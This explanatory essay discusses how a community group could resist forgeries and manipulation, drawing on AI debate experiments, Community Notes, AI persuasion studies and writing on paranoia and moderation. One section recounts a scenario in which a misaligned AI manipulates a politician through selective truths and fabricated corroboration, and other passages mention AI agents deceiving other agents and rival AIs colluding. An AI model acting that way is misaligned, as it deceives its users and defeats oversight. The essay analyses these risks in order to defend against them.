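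The result supports adversarial hearings, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. If the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.4. One such verdict against the treasurer would raise the probability that she is corrupt from 20% to about 25%. Weighted votes by several judges were right 65.3% of the time, a ratio of 1.9. A real panel can also send for documents and call witnesses, which these judges couldn't.

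When panels of similar judges talked among themselves, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. The association should therefore pick panel members who differ in background and sympathies, and have them write down their verdicts before they confer.

A manipulator will also argue more cunningly than an honest advocate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Neither side could invent facts, but in most debates one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating its first impression, arguing fallaciously, adding jargon or going on at length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or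 not it was accusing the real culprit. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which tricks worked. It may also overstate their average effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

The two experiments used different materials, so their figures can't strictly be combined. But if an honest side that would win 57.6% of debates lost 8.6 percentage points to its opponent's tricks, it would win 49%, and its advantage would be gone. The panel can reduce this risk by giving both sides the same word limit and asking them to explain technical terms in plain English.

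*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the advocates could read a passage that the judge couldn't. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that debate worked by bringing out evidence as well as by exposing bad reasoning. Nobody had forged those passages. If Ellis can forge documents perfectly whenever he needs to, bringing out more of them won't help unless some come from sources he can't tamper with.

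AI judges aren't an obvious substitute for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most weaker models had no comparable gain. AI judges can also be misled. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents told to deceive raised the rate at which other agents approved flawed requests by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for agents told to persuade. An AI that screens evidence for the association would need access to the original records, because the person making a claim shouldn't be its only source of facts.

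### Notes that both sides find helpful

A debate needs a judge, and a large online group may not have one that everybody accepts. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write explanations to appear under misleading posts, and other users decide which to show. The system selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because the larger camp would win every time under a simple majority vote.

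Contributors first rate each note as helpful or unhelpful. The scoring software uses everyone's past ratings to place raters on a scale, so that people who usually disagree end up far apart. Nobody has to declare a political party. The software then splits the ratings into parts, roughly as follows:

predicted rating = rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

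The generosity term accounts for people who approve of everything. The last term absorbs support from only one camp. X shows the note if the remaining part, its general helpfulness, is high enough.

Suppose the association used this method for notes about the recording, with 80 raters who support the treasurer and 20 who oppose her. One note reads, "The sender is anonymous and has not supplied the original file." Another reads, "The treasurer is the victim of a smear."

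| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Share of all 100 raters | Midpoint of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No original file | 70% | 60% | 68% | 65% |
| Victim of a smear | 95% | 5% | 77% | 50% |

The second note would win a majority vote. If the threshold is a midpoint of 60%, only the first note appears, and it is the one that contains a claim readers can check.

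The method resists crude attacks. Suppose the manipulator writes a note saying that the recording is certainly real, which 90% of opponents and 10% of supporters rate as helpful. Its midpoint is 50%. Adding thousands of fake opponents who approve of the note could raise the midpoint to at most 55%. To raise it further, he would need fake supporters. If 23 of his accounts behaved like supporters long enough to be classed with them and then approved the note, the midpoint would pass 60%.

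Blocking a good note is easier, because the note about the missing file would fall below the threshold if five accounts that had posed as opponents rated it unhelpful. Swarms of AI accounts would be well suited to both attacks, so the association should accept ratings only from people on its membership roll.

Another weakness is delay, because a note can't appear until enough people from both camps have rated it. If half of a post's eventual readers see it within three hours, and the note takes that long to be approved, at least half will miss the note unless they come back. Forethought reports that AI programs have begun writing notes for X. They can supply a draft much sooner, but human raters must still approve it. Forethought suggests using software to predict which notes a broad range of readers would approve, and showing those at once. This would shorten the delay, but anyone who learned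 how to satisfy the predictor could get their own notes shown before any reader had objected.

Notes cover only a fraction of posts on X. The method also tends to produce no result on the most divisive questions, because few notes about them will satisfy both camps.

Agreement between camps can show that a note is helpful without showing that it is true, since both camps may be relying on the same undetectable fake. The association should therefore use notes mainly for facts about where a claim came from, and let the panel decide guilt.

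### Could a very capable AI persuade without lying?

A manipulator who never states a falsehood would satisfy a rule that statements be accurate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that highly capable AI could often persuade people by highlighting some of the evidence and ignoring the rest. The writer, who thinks most people underestimate the danger, admits that the essay doesn't justify this claim strongly. The writer also doubts that such an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and considers a more modest deception.

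In its main example, an AI tries to make a politician distrust a loyal adviser. After months of giving the politician excellent advice, the AI mentions that the adviser may be undermining him. His chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's past recommendations were poor, and letters arrive from constituents demanding the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The AI has influenced or fabricated much of this. When the politician asks it for the case for the adviser, it gives him the weakest arguments available.

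The essay answers three objections. AI might spread too slowly through government to have this influence, but officials already use it widely. People might be too stubborn to believe the AI, but a politician who ignores his best adviser will lose to rivals who listen to theirs. Finally, somebody might expose the lie, but people have often kept false beliefs despite efforts to correct them, and the AI may control which corrections the politician sees. A rival AI could expose the lie, but it might collude with the first one or never see the relevant exchange.

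Experiments partly support this view. In the planting experiments, GPT-4o still increased belief by 4.6 points when instructed to use only accurate arguments. Without that instruction, even the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that a series of true statements can lead people to a false belief, and that a fact-checker who examines the statements one at a time may find nothing to correct.

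There are also good replies to the essay. Requiring accuracy cut the model's power to mislead by more than half but left its power to correct almost intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selecting true facts works nearly as well as lying. Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from tailoring arguments to individuals, which casts some doubt on the essay's prediction that an AI's knowledge of its user will make it far more persuasive. They also point out that psychological limits may restrict how far anyone can be persuaded.

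None of this settles the dispute, because the experiments tested short conversations with an unfamiliar AI, and participants could look up whatever they liked afterwards. The essay is about an adviser that has earned trust over months and shapes most of what its user reads. The disagreement is largely about whether people will keep sources of information that the AI doesn't control.

Suppose the politician starts with a 5% suspicion that his adviser is disloyal, and thinks the AI is 19 times as likely to accuse a disloyal adviser as a loyal one. The accusation raises his suspicion to 50%. If he counts the chief of staff's remark and the think tank's report as independent evidence, each three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal, his suspicion rises to 90%. But if both came from the AI, he should have stayed at 50%. The figure of 19 is also doubtful, because he based it on months of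 warnings that the AI had no reason to falsify. If the AI would have accused the adviser whether loyal or not, its accusation is no evidence and he should go back to 5%.

The essay recommends using several AI systems with conflicting goals, placed where they can catch each other's lies. It advises against large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate. A small association can apply the same idea without software by having someone read the original contract file before reading a summary of it.

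### How a group could test itself

In the experiments, strangers read about subjects someone else had chosen. An association that wants to know whether its own discussions favour the truth can plant false claims and count how many its members catch. It must also count the true claims they wrongly reject, because a group that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones.

The members first vote to allow a test at an unannounced time in the coming year. They agree that no test claim will accuse a real person or affect anyone's vote, money or safety. Two testers, one from each side of the association's usual quarrels, then write 20 false claims and 20 equally surprising true ones, on matters such as when the hall got its boiler or who donated the piano. They support the false claims with convincing forgeries of the association's old paperwork. Each false claim should conflict with some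 record that the testers have left alone, such as the original minute book, because otherwise members would have no way to tell that it is false.

Before starting, the testers publish a hash of the full list. They can't then alter the list to improve the score, and a member who circulates a real forgery can't claim that it was part of the test.

To find out whether discussion helps, the testers randomly split the members into two halves. One half discusses claims 1 to 20 before voting on them and votes on claims 21 to 40 without discussion. The other half does the reverse, so every claim gets one verdict with discussion and one without. Each set of 20 contains ten false claims. Suppose the first two rows below show the results. The next year, the association adopts a rule that members must reject any claim without two sources, and repeats the test with new claims. The last column assumes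 that 20% of the surprising claims members meet in ordinary life are false.

| Method | False claims rejected | True claims wrongly rejected | Wrong verdicts per 100 ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 29 |
| Vote after discussion | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 18 |
| Discussion with the two-source rule | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 |

Discussion helped in both respects. After it, members were 4.7 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one (70% ÷ 15%), up from 2.2 times without it. With the two-source rule, out of 100 ordinary claims, they would miss three false ones instead of six, but would wrongly reject 32 true ones instead of 12. If the association counted only the fakes it caught, it would see the improvement but not the extra rejections of true claims. The rule is worth keeping only where believing a false claim does more than about seven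 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That might be so for requests to change a supplier's bank details, but probably isn't for news about the boiler.

Forty claims is a small sample, so the improvement from 11 fakes caught to 14 could easily be luck. A group that catches 14 fakes out of 20 might have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The association should repeat the test for several years before relying on the difference. It should also expect to do somewhat worse against a real manipulator, because members who know a test is coming will be more suspicious than usual.

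When the test ends, the testers tell everyone which claims were false and show them the records that contradict each one. Some evidence suggests that this undoes the harm. After the first planting experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That correction came within minutes, though, so the testers shouldn't leave a false claim standing for months.

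Once the basic test works, the testers can add a few sets of true facts chosen to mislead, such as five complaints about a caterer taken from 200 reviews. They would then count how often anyone asked to see the other 195.

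## Deciding what and whom to shut out

If the tests show that members still miss most fakes after discussing them, the association may want to ignore some sources entirely or expel people it suspects of deceiving it. But a source that contains lies may also contain some truth, and a manipulator may want certain people expelled.

### Corrupt sellers and corrupt inspectors

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in *Paranoia* (2025) that people in many fields make worse decisions than they used to, despite having more information. He thinks the main reason is that they have to guard against competent deceivers. He begins with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market, in which sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons") but buyers can't tell.

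Suppose ten sound cars are for sale, each worth £10,000 to a buyer. Five of the owners would accept £7,000 and the other five want £8,500. Then five people arrive with lemons worth £2,000 each, which buyers can't tell from the sound cars. The average car is now worth £7,333, so buyers won't pay more than that, and the owners who want £8,500 leave. That lowers the average to £6,000, so the other five owners leave too, and none of the sound cars are sold.

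An honest inspector could rescue the market for the price of an inspection. But Habryka imagines that the man selling the lemons also owns the inspection firm, and has just opened another business that certifies inspectors. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that any given inspector works for him and passes every car. A car that passes is then 80% likely to be sound, which makes it worth £8,400. The owners who want £8,500 still leave. A car that passes is then worth £7,333, and the other five owners stay, so half of the good sales still happen.

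Similarly, if the members discount every recording, a real whistle-blower has less reason to risk making one, while a forger who risks almost nothing may keep sending them.

Habryka admits that nobody really knows what to do about an opponent who predicts how people will check information and corrupts the checks. In practice, he says, people ignore information, remove suspected deceivers or make themselves hard to predict. He considers these responses broadly appropriate, though they are far from ideal and often look insane from outside.

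Habryka did the first of these early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He believed that the US Centers for Disease Control was lying about masks to save them for workers, and he couldn't tell its good scientists from its bad ones, so he ignored nearly everything it said. Some readers replied that the agency had been honestly mistaken about how the virus spread. Error and deception can look the same, so if those readers are right, he easily could have mistaken one for the other.

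Institutions restrict information as well. American courts keep much evidence from juries, and government departments may accept only official figures. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded that the United States faced about 600,000 opponents, when the accepted figure was about 250,000. By his own account, a colleague rejected even a compromise of 500,000 because it "wasn't official", and the agency eventually accepted 299,000. Accepting only official figures stops people from slipping convenient numbers into an argument, but it also lets whoever controls those figures mislead everyone at once.

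Habryka illustrates removal with President Truman's 1947 order to screen federal employees for loyalty, under which even "sympathetic association" with a listed organisation could count against someone. There were real spies to find. Soviet messages the US government released in 1995 confirmed that Julius Rosenberg, whom it had executed in 1953 with his wife Ethel, had run a productive spy ring. But prosecutors never used the messages at the trial, relying instead on testimony from the couple's collaborators, and many people thought the couple innocent. A government may be able to identify suspects from secret evidence, but it can't use that evidence to reassure the public while keeping it secret.

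Habryka's example of unpredictability is Richard Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons. A reader objected that this was just a threat, and Habryka conceded that he wasn't very happy with the example.

Random audits work better. Suppose the association can afford to audit two of its ten contracts each year. If it always picks the two largest, a corrupt treasurer can safely take bribes on the other eight. If it picks two at random and she has taken bribes on five, it has a 78% chance of auditing at least one of those five. The committee should use dice, because people who choose whatever feels random tend to follow patterns that a clever opponent can learn.

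### An opponent who can predict you

In a sequel, *Diagonalization* (2025), Habryka explains why he chose these three responses. He first imagines an opponent who can predict everything his target will do, as often as the opponent likes and with almost no effort. The opponent can test messages on his model of her until he finds one that makes her do what he wants. She can't do the same to him, because each prediction would then have to include the other, without end. Her best option is to assume that he will answer any choice in the way that hurts her most, and to pick the choice that leaves her least badly off.

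A real manipulator has to work harder. He must learn enough about the committee to model it and predict its decisions. He must also find a message that will work whatever the committee hears from sources he doesn't control.

Each of Habryka's responses makes part of this harder for the manipulator. If the committee removes the manipulator's friend, the manipulator loses his information about how it thinks. If it ignores anonymous email, he has to find something to say on the forum that will outweigh the bank's records. And if its reactions are partly random, he needs many more trials to predict them. One trial on an accurate model is enough for a committee that always reacts the same way, but if a message works 60% of the time, he needs about 100 to be fairly confident that it works more often than not.

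Acting erratically won't help against an opponent who can predict everything, because the erratic act may be what he wants. Swindlers often succeed by persuading people to depart from their normal procedure. The committee can avoid this by agreeing on a short list of safe actions and choosing among them by lot, as it does when it draws two contracts to audit.

Habryka concedes that the model leaves out many of the most effective defences, including independent auditors, networks of trust, randomised experiments and getting better at working things out for oneself. The model contains only the opponent and his target, so nobody else can help her. It also covers only how to make her harder to hurt, although Habryka ranks learning to think from first principles as roughly the best strategy. The omissions matter a great deal to the association, because members who shut out everybody they can't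 be sure of would also lose the bank, the surveyors and the panel, which are all third parties.

A manipulator can also create paranoia on purpose. A commenter on *Paranoia* points out that cults teach their members to distrust the outside world until the cult is the only source they believe, and that politicians start purges they expect to target their enemies. Habryka agrees that the methods people use to steady themselves can be turned against them. If the association has an honest auditor, the manipulator could forge signs that somebody is leaking its plans and let the frightened members expel her.

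The same comments include gentler alternatives. One reader relies on recommendations from friends. Another describes a dictator who surrounds himself with people he knew before he took power, when they had little reason to lie to him. A third calls for open investigations, such as public courts, which Habryka considers among the best tools for making an environment less paranoid.

### Refusing to be convinced

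Members can also shut out arguments, whoever makes them. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander argues that people are often right to ignore an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it.

As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted each other, since the story of Noah's Flood can't commemorate both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

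If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to someone as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true (the likelihood ratio is 1), and they are right to keep the belief they started with. People may be able to find out how gullible they are by reading theories that contradict each other. At most one of five such theories can be right, so someone who is convinced by each in turn is wrong at least four times out of five.

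Before its hearing, the association could ask volunteers to write the strongest case they can against each of three officers, two of whom nobody suspects. Suppose the volunteers could make a convincing case against 95% of guilty officers and 90% of innocent ones. A convincing case against the treasurer would then be only about 1.06 times as likely if the treasurer were guilty as if the treasurer were innocent.

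Alexander accepts that this attitude protects false beliefs as well as true ones. People reject what sounds weird to them, and in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He thinks people who take every argument seriously are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He therefore trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and distrusts it mainly in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

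A law student who commented on the essay gives an example of the harm that good arguments can do. When American states forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit, nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific reasons. Pierce Butler, the only Supreme Court justice to dissent when the court approved the practice, gave no reasons. The student admits that Butler may just have been lucky.

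Software may make Alexander's attitude reasonable for far more people. Wei Dai, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagined a system that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. People could not then join a discussion without risking their values. Another writer replied that most people may already live in such a world. On this view, taking arguments at face value is a weakness, so people sensibly ask whether the speaker seems friendly instead.

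In the experiments, AI systems promoted conspiracy theories about as successfully as they refuted them, which gives some support to this worry. But a manipulator can also fake friendliness. Refusing to be persuaded is safest when a person can fall back on something the manipulator couldn't have shaped, such as a belief she held before the dispute or a record she can check.

### Screening messages by their effects

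The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that people could protect themselves from persuasive software by having automated systems read each message first and warn them how it is likely to affect them. He argues that manipulators choose a message because they can predict it will make the recipient act in a way she wouldn't endorse on reflection. A defender with equally good software could make the same prediction without having to find out who sent the message or why.

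Christiano also expects strangers to put down deposits, or accept legal liability, before anyone reads their messages. Suppose the deposit is £50 and the recipient's software later identifies one in ten manipulative messages. A manipulator then loses an average of £5 per message, or £5,000 for 1,000 messages. If the software wrongly penalises 1% of honest messages, an honest stranger loses an average of 50p per message.

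Dai doubts that software could separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. He imagines an AI that seems to discuss ethics normally but always chooses whichever plausible reply moves the listener towards a particular conclusion. Christiano answers that, over several exchanges, the listener's software would detect that the errors all push in one direction.

Suppose an ordinary reply is equally likely to push her either way, while the AI writes four drafts of each reply and sends the one that pushes hardest towards its conclusion. The AI's replies will then push her that way 94% of the time. Ten such replies in a row would occur in about half of the AI's conversations, but in only one ordinary conversation in 1,024. But an honest person who is right may also push in one direction ten times in a row. Christiano grants that the software may be unable to distinguish the two when the right answer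 depends on facts that other people know and the listener doesn't.

The same difficulty limits what screening can do about perfect fakes. Software could predict that the treasurer's recording would change 50 votes, but a genuine recording would change them too. The committee could still use the prediction to decide which of its messages to investigate first. Screening also depends on the association's software being as good as the manipulator's, which an association run by volunteers can't count on.

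Dai also worries that a filter could freeze people's opinions. Suppose it flags any message that doesn't sound like its supposed sender, in case somebody has manipulated him. A person who sincerely changed his mind would find his friends' software blocking him, and attempts to correct the filter might look like attacks on it. Christiano thinks the problem isn't especially hard in principle but may still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

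### Looking for ten manipulators among 1,000 people

If members can't filter the messages, they may try to find the people who send them. Suppose an association has 1,000 members, 10 of whom are manipulators, and a test that catches 90% of manipulators but wrongly flags 5% of honest members. The test will flag 9 manipulators and about 50 honest people, so only about 15% of those flagged are manipulators. Because honest members outnumber manipulators 99 to 1, even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

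If the test can't detect manipulators at all, it flags manipulators and honest people at the same rate, and only 1% of the people it flags are manipulators, so a purge based on it would be no better than removing people at random. A group facing perfect fakes may well be in this position without knowing it, because the test would still produce a list of suspects.

| How members come under suspicion | Flagged | Manipulators among them | Share who are manipulators |
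|---|---|---|---|
| Test that can't detect manipulators | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Test that catches 90% | 58.5 | 9 | 15% |
| Same test, after each manipulator frames five more honest members | 108.5 | 9 | 8% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 10.6 | 8.1 | 77% |

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. A single test that still catches 90% could wrongly flag no more than about one honest member in 2,000 if the share is to reach 95%. That would be remarkably accurate for any method of judging people's intentions.

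Repeated purges can increase the proportion of skilled manipulators in an organisation. Habryka thinks that a new chief executive may be right to dismiss almost everyone in a badly corrupted organisation, but warns against purging so hard that only competent schemers remain. Suppose five of the ten manipulators are so skilled that each purge removes only 2% of them, but 5% of honest members. After ten purges, nearly 400 honest members have gone, and the skilled manipulators' share of the membership has risen from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

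### An immune system or a court

LessWrong's moderators and users argued over how to make such judgements in December 2019, when the moderator Vaniver (2019) announced a ban on a long-standing user. Vaniver justified the ban by saying that the user reasoned with others in manipulative ways that would make the site worse at finding the truth. The decision relied partly on in-person meetings and material from other sites.

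Vaniver distinguished between two kinds of suspect author. A physics journal that receives a paper from a convicted murderer should judge it like any other, because his crime has no bearing on the physics. But a trading fund that receives an investment idea from a convicted fraudster should doubt its ability to spot a trap. Vaniver thought the site's situation was closer to the fund's.

Vaniver also argued that a community needs an immune system, because it isn't enough for each member to avoid being fooled. Several people may privately distrust someone without knowing that others do, and they are least likely to speak up if they think he silences his critics. Vaniver compared acting early against such a person to punishing drunk drivers before they crash. The comparison holds only if the moderators can recognise comparable warning signs, and Vaniver admitted that they hadn't convincingly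 explained how.

The programmer and writer Zack M. Davis thought the community had learned more from people who published specific accounts, which he compared to court testimony. Others could examine those accounts and look for evidence against them. He warned that if members instead shun someone because moderators have declared him manipulative, high-ranking people can use the same method to silence rivals and whistle-blowers. He also doubted that the stated reason for the ban was the real one.

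Vaniver replied that the published accounts had mattered mainly because they led to private conversations, which were more persuasive. Nobody had a clear mandate to try the case, and unlike a judge or jury, people who published their findings could be sued for libel.

They also disagreed about criteria. A speed limit works because everybody knows what it is, but Vaniver doubted that anyone could write an equally clear rule against people who follow the letter of a law and defy its spirit. Publishing the signs that moderators look for would also help manipulators avoid showing them. One user answered that he couldn't tell what the moderators were even trying to detect.

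Wei Dai asked for a full explanation, partly so that readers could protect themselves from similar tactics. He thought moderators should have to give specific reasons for every significant ban, to make it harder to gradually ban more and more people. Vaniver estimated that writing out the case would take 20 hours, on top of the 10 or 20 already spent on the announcement. Some of the evidence was private, and Vaniver feared that an explanation based on only part of the evidence would mislead people.

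Vaniver is right that published criteria help manipulators, but they also help honest people. Suppose publishing the test's criteria lets most manipulators evade it, so it catches 3 of the 10 instead of 9. Suppose it also lets honest members avoid suspicious behaviour and point out mistakes, so the test wrongly flags only 1% of them. The test then flags about 13 people, of whom 23% are manipulators, compared with 15% when the criteria were secret. The association catches six fewer manipulators but makes about 40 fewer false accusations.

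A group can keep some of both benefits by publishing what it forbids and keeping secret how it looks for offenders. Tax authorities publish the tax rules without saying which returns they will examine. The association could likewise publish its conduct rules but not the patterns on the forum that lead it to investigate someone. Those patterns should only be a reason to investigate. Before punishing a member, the panel should show her the evidence and publish its reasons.

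LessWrong later gave fuller reasons for at least one ban. In an August 2025 post on moderation, Habryka explained why he was banning another user for three years and set out precedents for future cases. He had spent about 100 hours a year, in almost every one of the previous seven years, trying to get that user to comment the way he wanted. Someone argued in a May 2026 reply that the site had lost the critic best at exposing sloppy reasoning. Publishing the reasons didn't settle the dispute, but it let people who disagreed respond to specific reasons.

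### When shutting out is right

Sometimes a group should ignore a source because its members can't help trusting it too much. Suppose, as before, that 20% of treasurers are corrupt and there is an even chance that somebody would forge a recording of any given treasurer. Among 100 treasurers, recordings would appear against 18 of the 20 corrupt ones and about 40 of the 80 honest ones. Members who believed every recording would make about 42 mistakes, because they would remove the 40 or so honest treasurers and keep 2 corrupt ones. Members who ignored every recording would make only 20, because they would keep all the corrupt ones.

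Members who could give each recording its proper weight would do better than both groups, because they would use the recordings to decide whom to audit. This is a good reason to let a trained panel hear evidence that the whole membership shouldn't vote on. It isn't a reason to destroy the evidence, since a recording that is nearly worthless today may become useful if someone finds the phone that made it.

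Excluding people is harder to justify, because if the person is innocent, she suffers and the group loses whatever she would have said. Other members may keep quiet for fear of being next. So how sure the association should be depends on what it plans to do. In the table, which uses invented figures, the certainty needed is the harm to an innocent person divided by the sum of the two harms.

| Measure | Harm prevented if the member is a manipulator | Harm done if the member is innocent | Certainty needed |
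|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the member's posts by a day | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Remove the member from posts handling money or evidence | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Expel the member | 20 | 40 | 67% |

After one positive result from the 90% test, a member is 15% likely to be a manipulator, which justifies delaying her posts but not removing her from positions of trust or expelling her. After two positive results, she is 77% likely to be one, which justifies any of the three measures. Even then, removing her from positions of trust does slightly more good on average than expelling her, because it does much less harm if she is innocent.

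Expulsion is easiest to defend when nobody has to guess at the member's motives. If someone has repeatedly broken a published rule after warnings, for example by refusing to say where his accusations come from, the association can expel him whether he is a manipulator or just difficult to work with. It can also act at once when waiting would be dangerous. If the bank reports that an officer has tried to move £30,000 to an unknown account, the committee should suspend her access that afternoon and hold the hearing later.

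Whoever has the power to exclude people becomes a target for the manipulator. If he has a 10% chance of controlling any given moderator and has to win over each separately, requiring two out of three to agree, instead of letting one decide alone, lowers his chance of controlling exclusions from 10% to 2.8%. The association should also let an excluded member appeal to people who took no part in the decision, and end each exclusion after a fixed period unless the panel renews it.

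None of these measures affects the anonymous person who sent the treasurer's recording. But the members can agree to give any anonymous file they receive to the panel instead of forwarding it. The panel would still hear a genuine whistle-blower, and a forger could no longer reach every member before anyone had checked the file.
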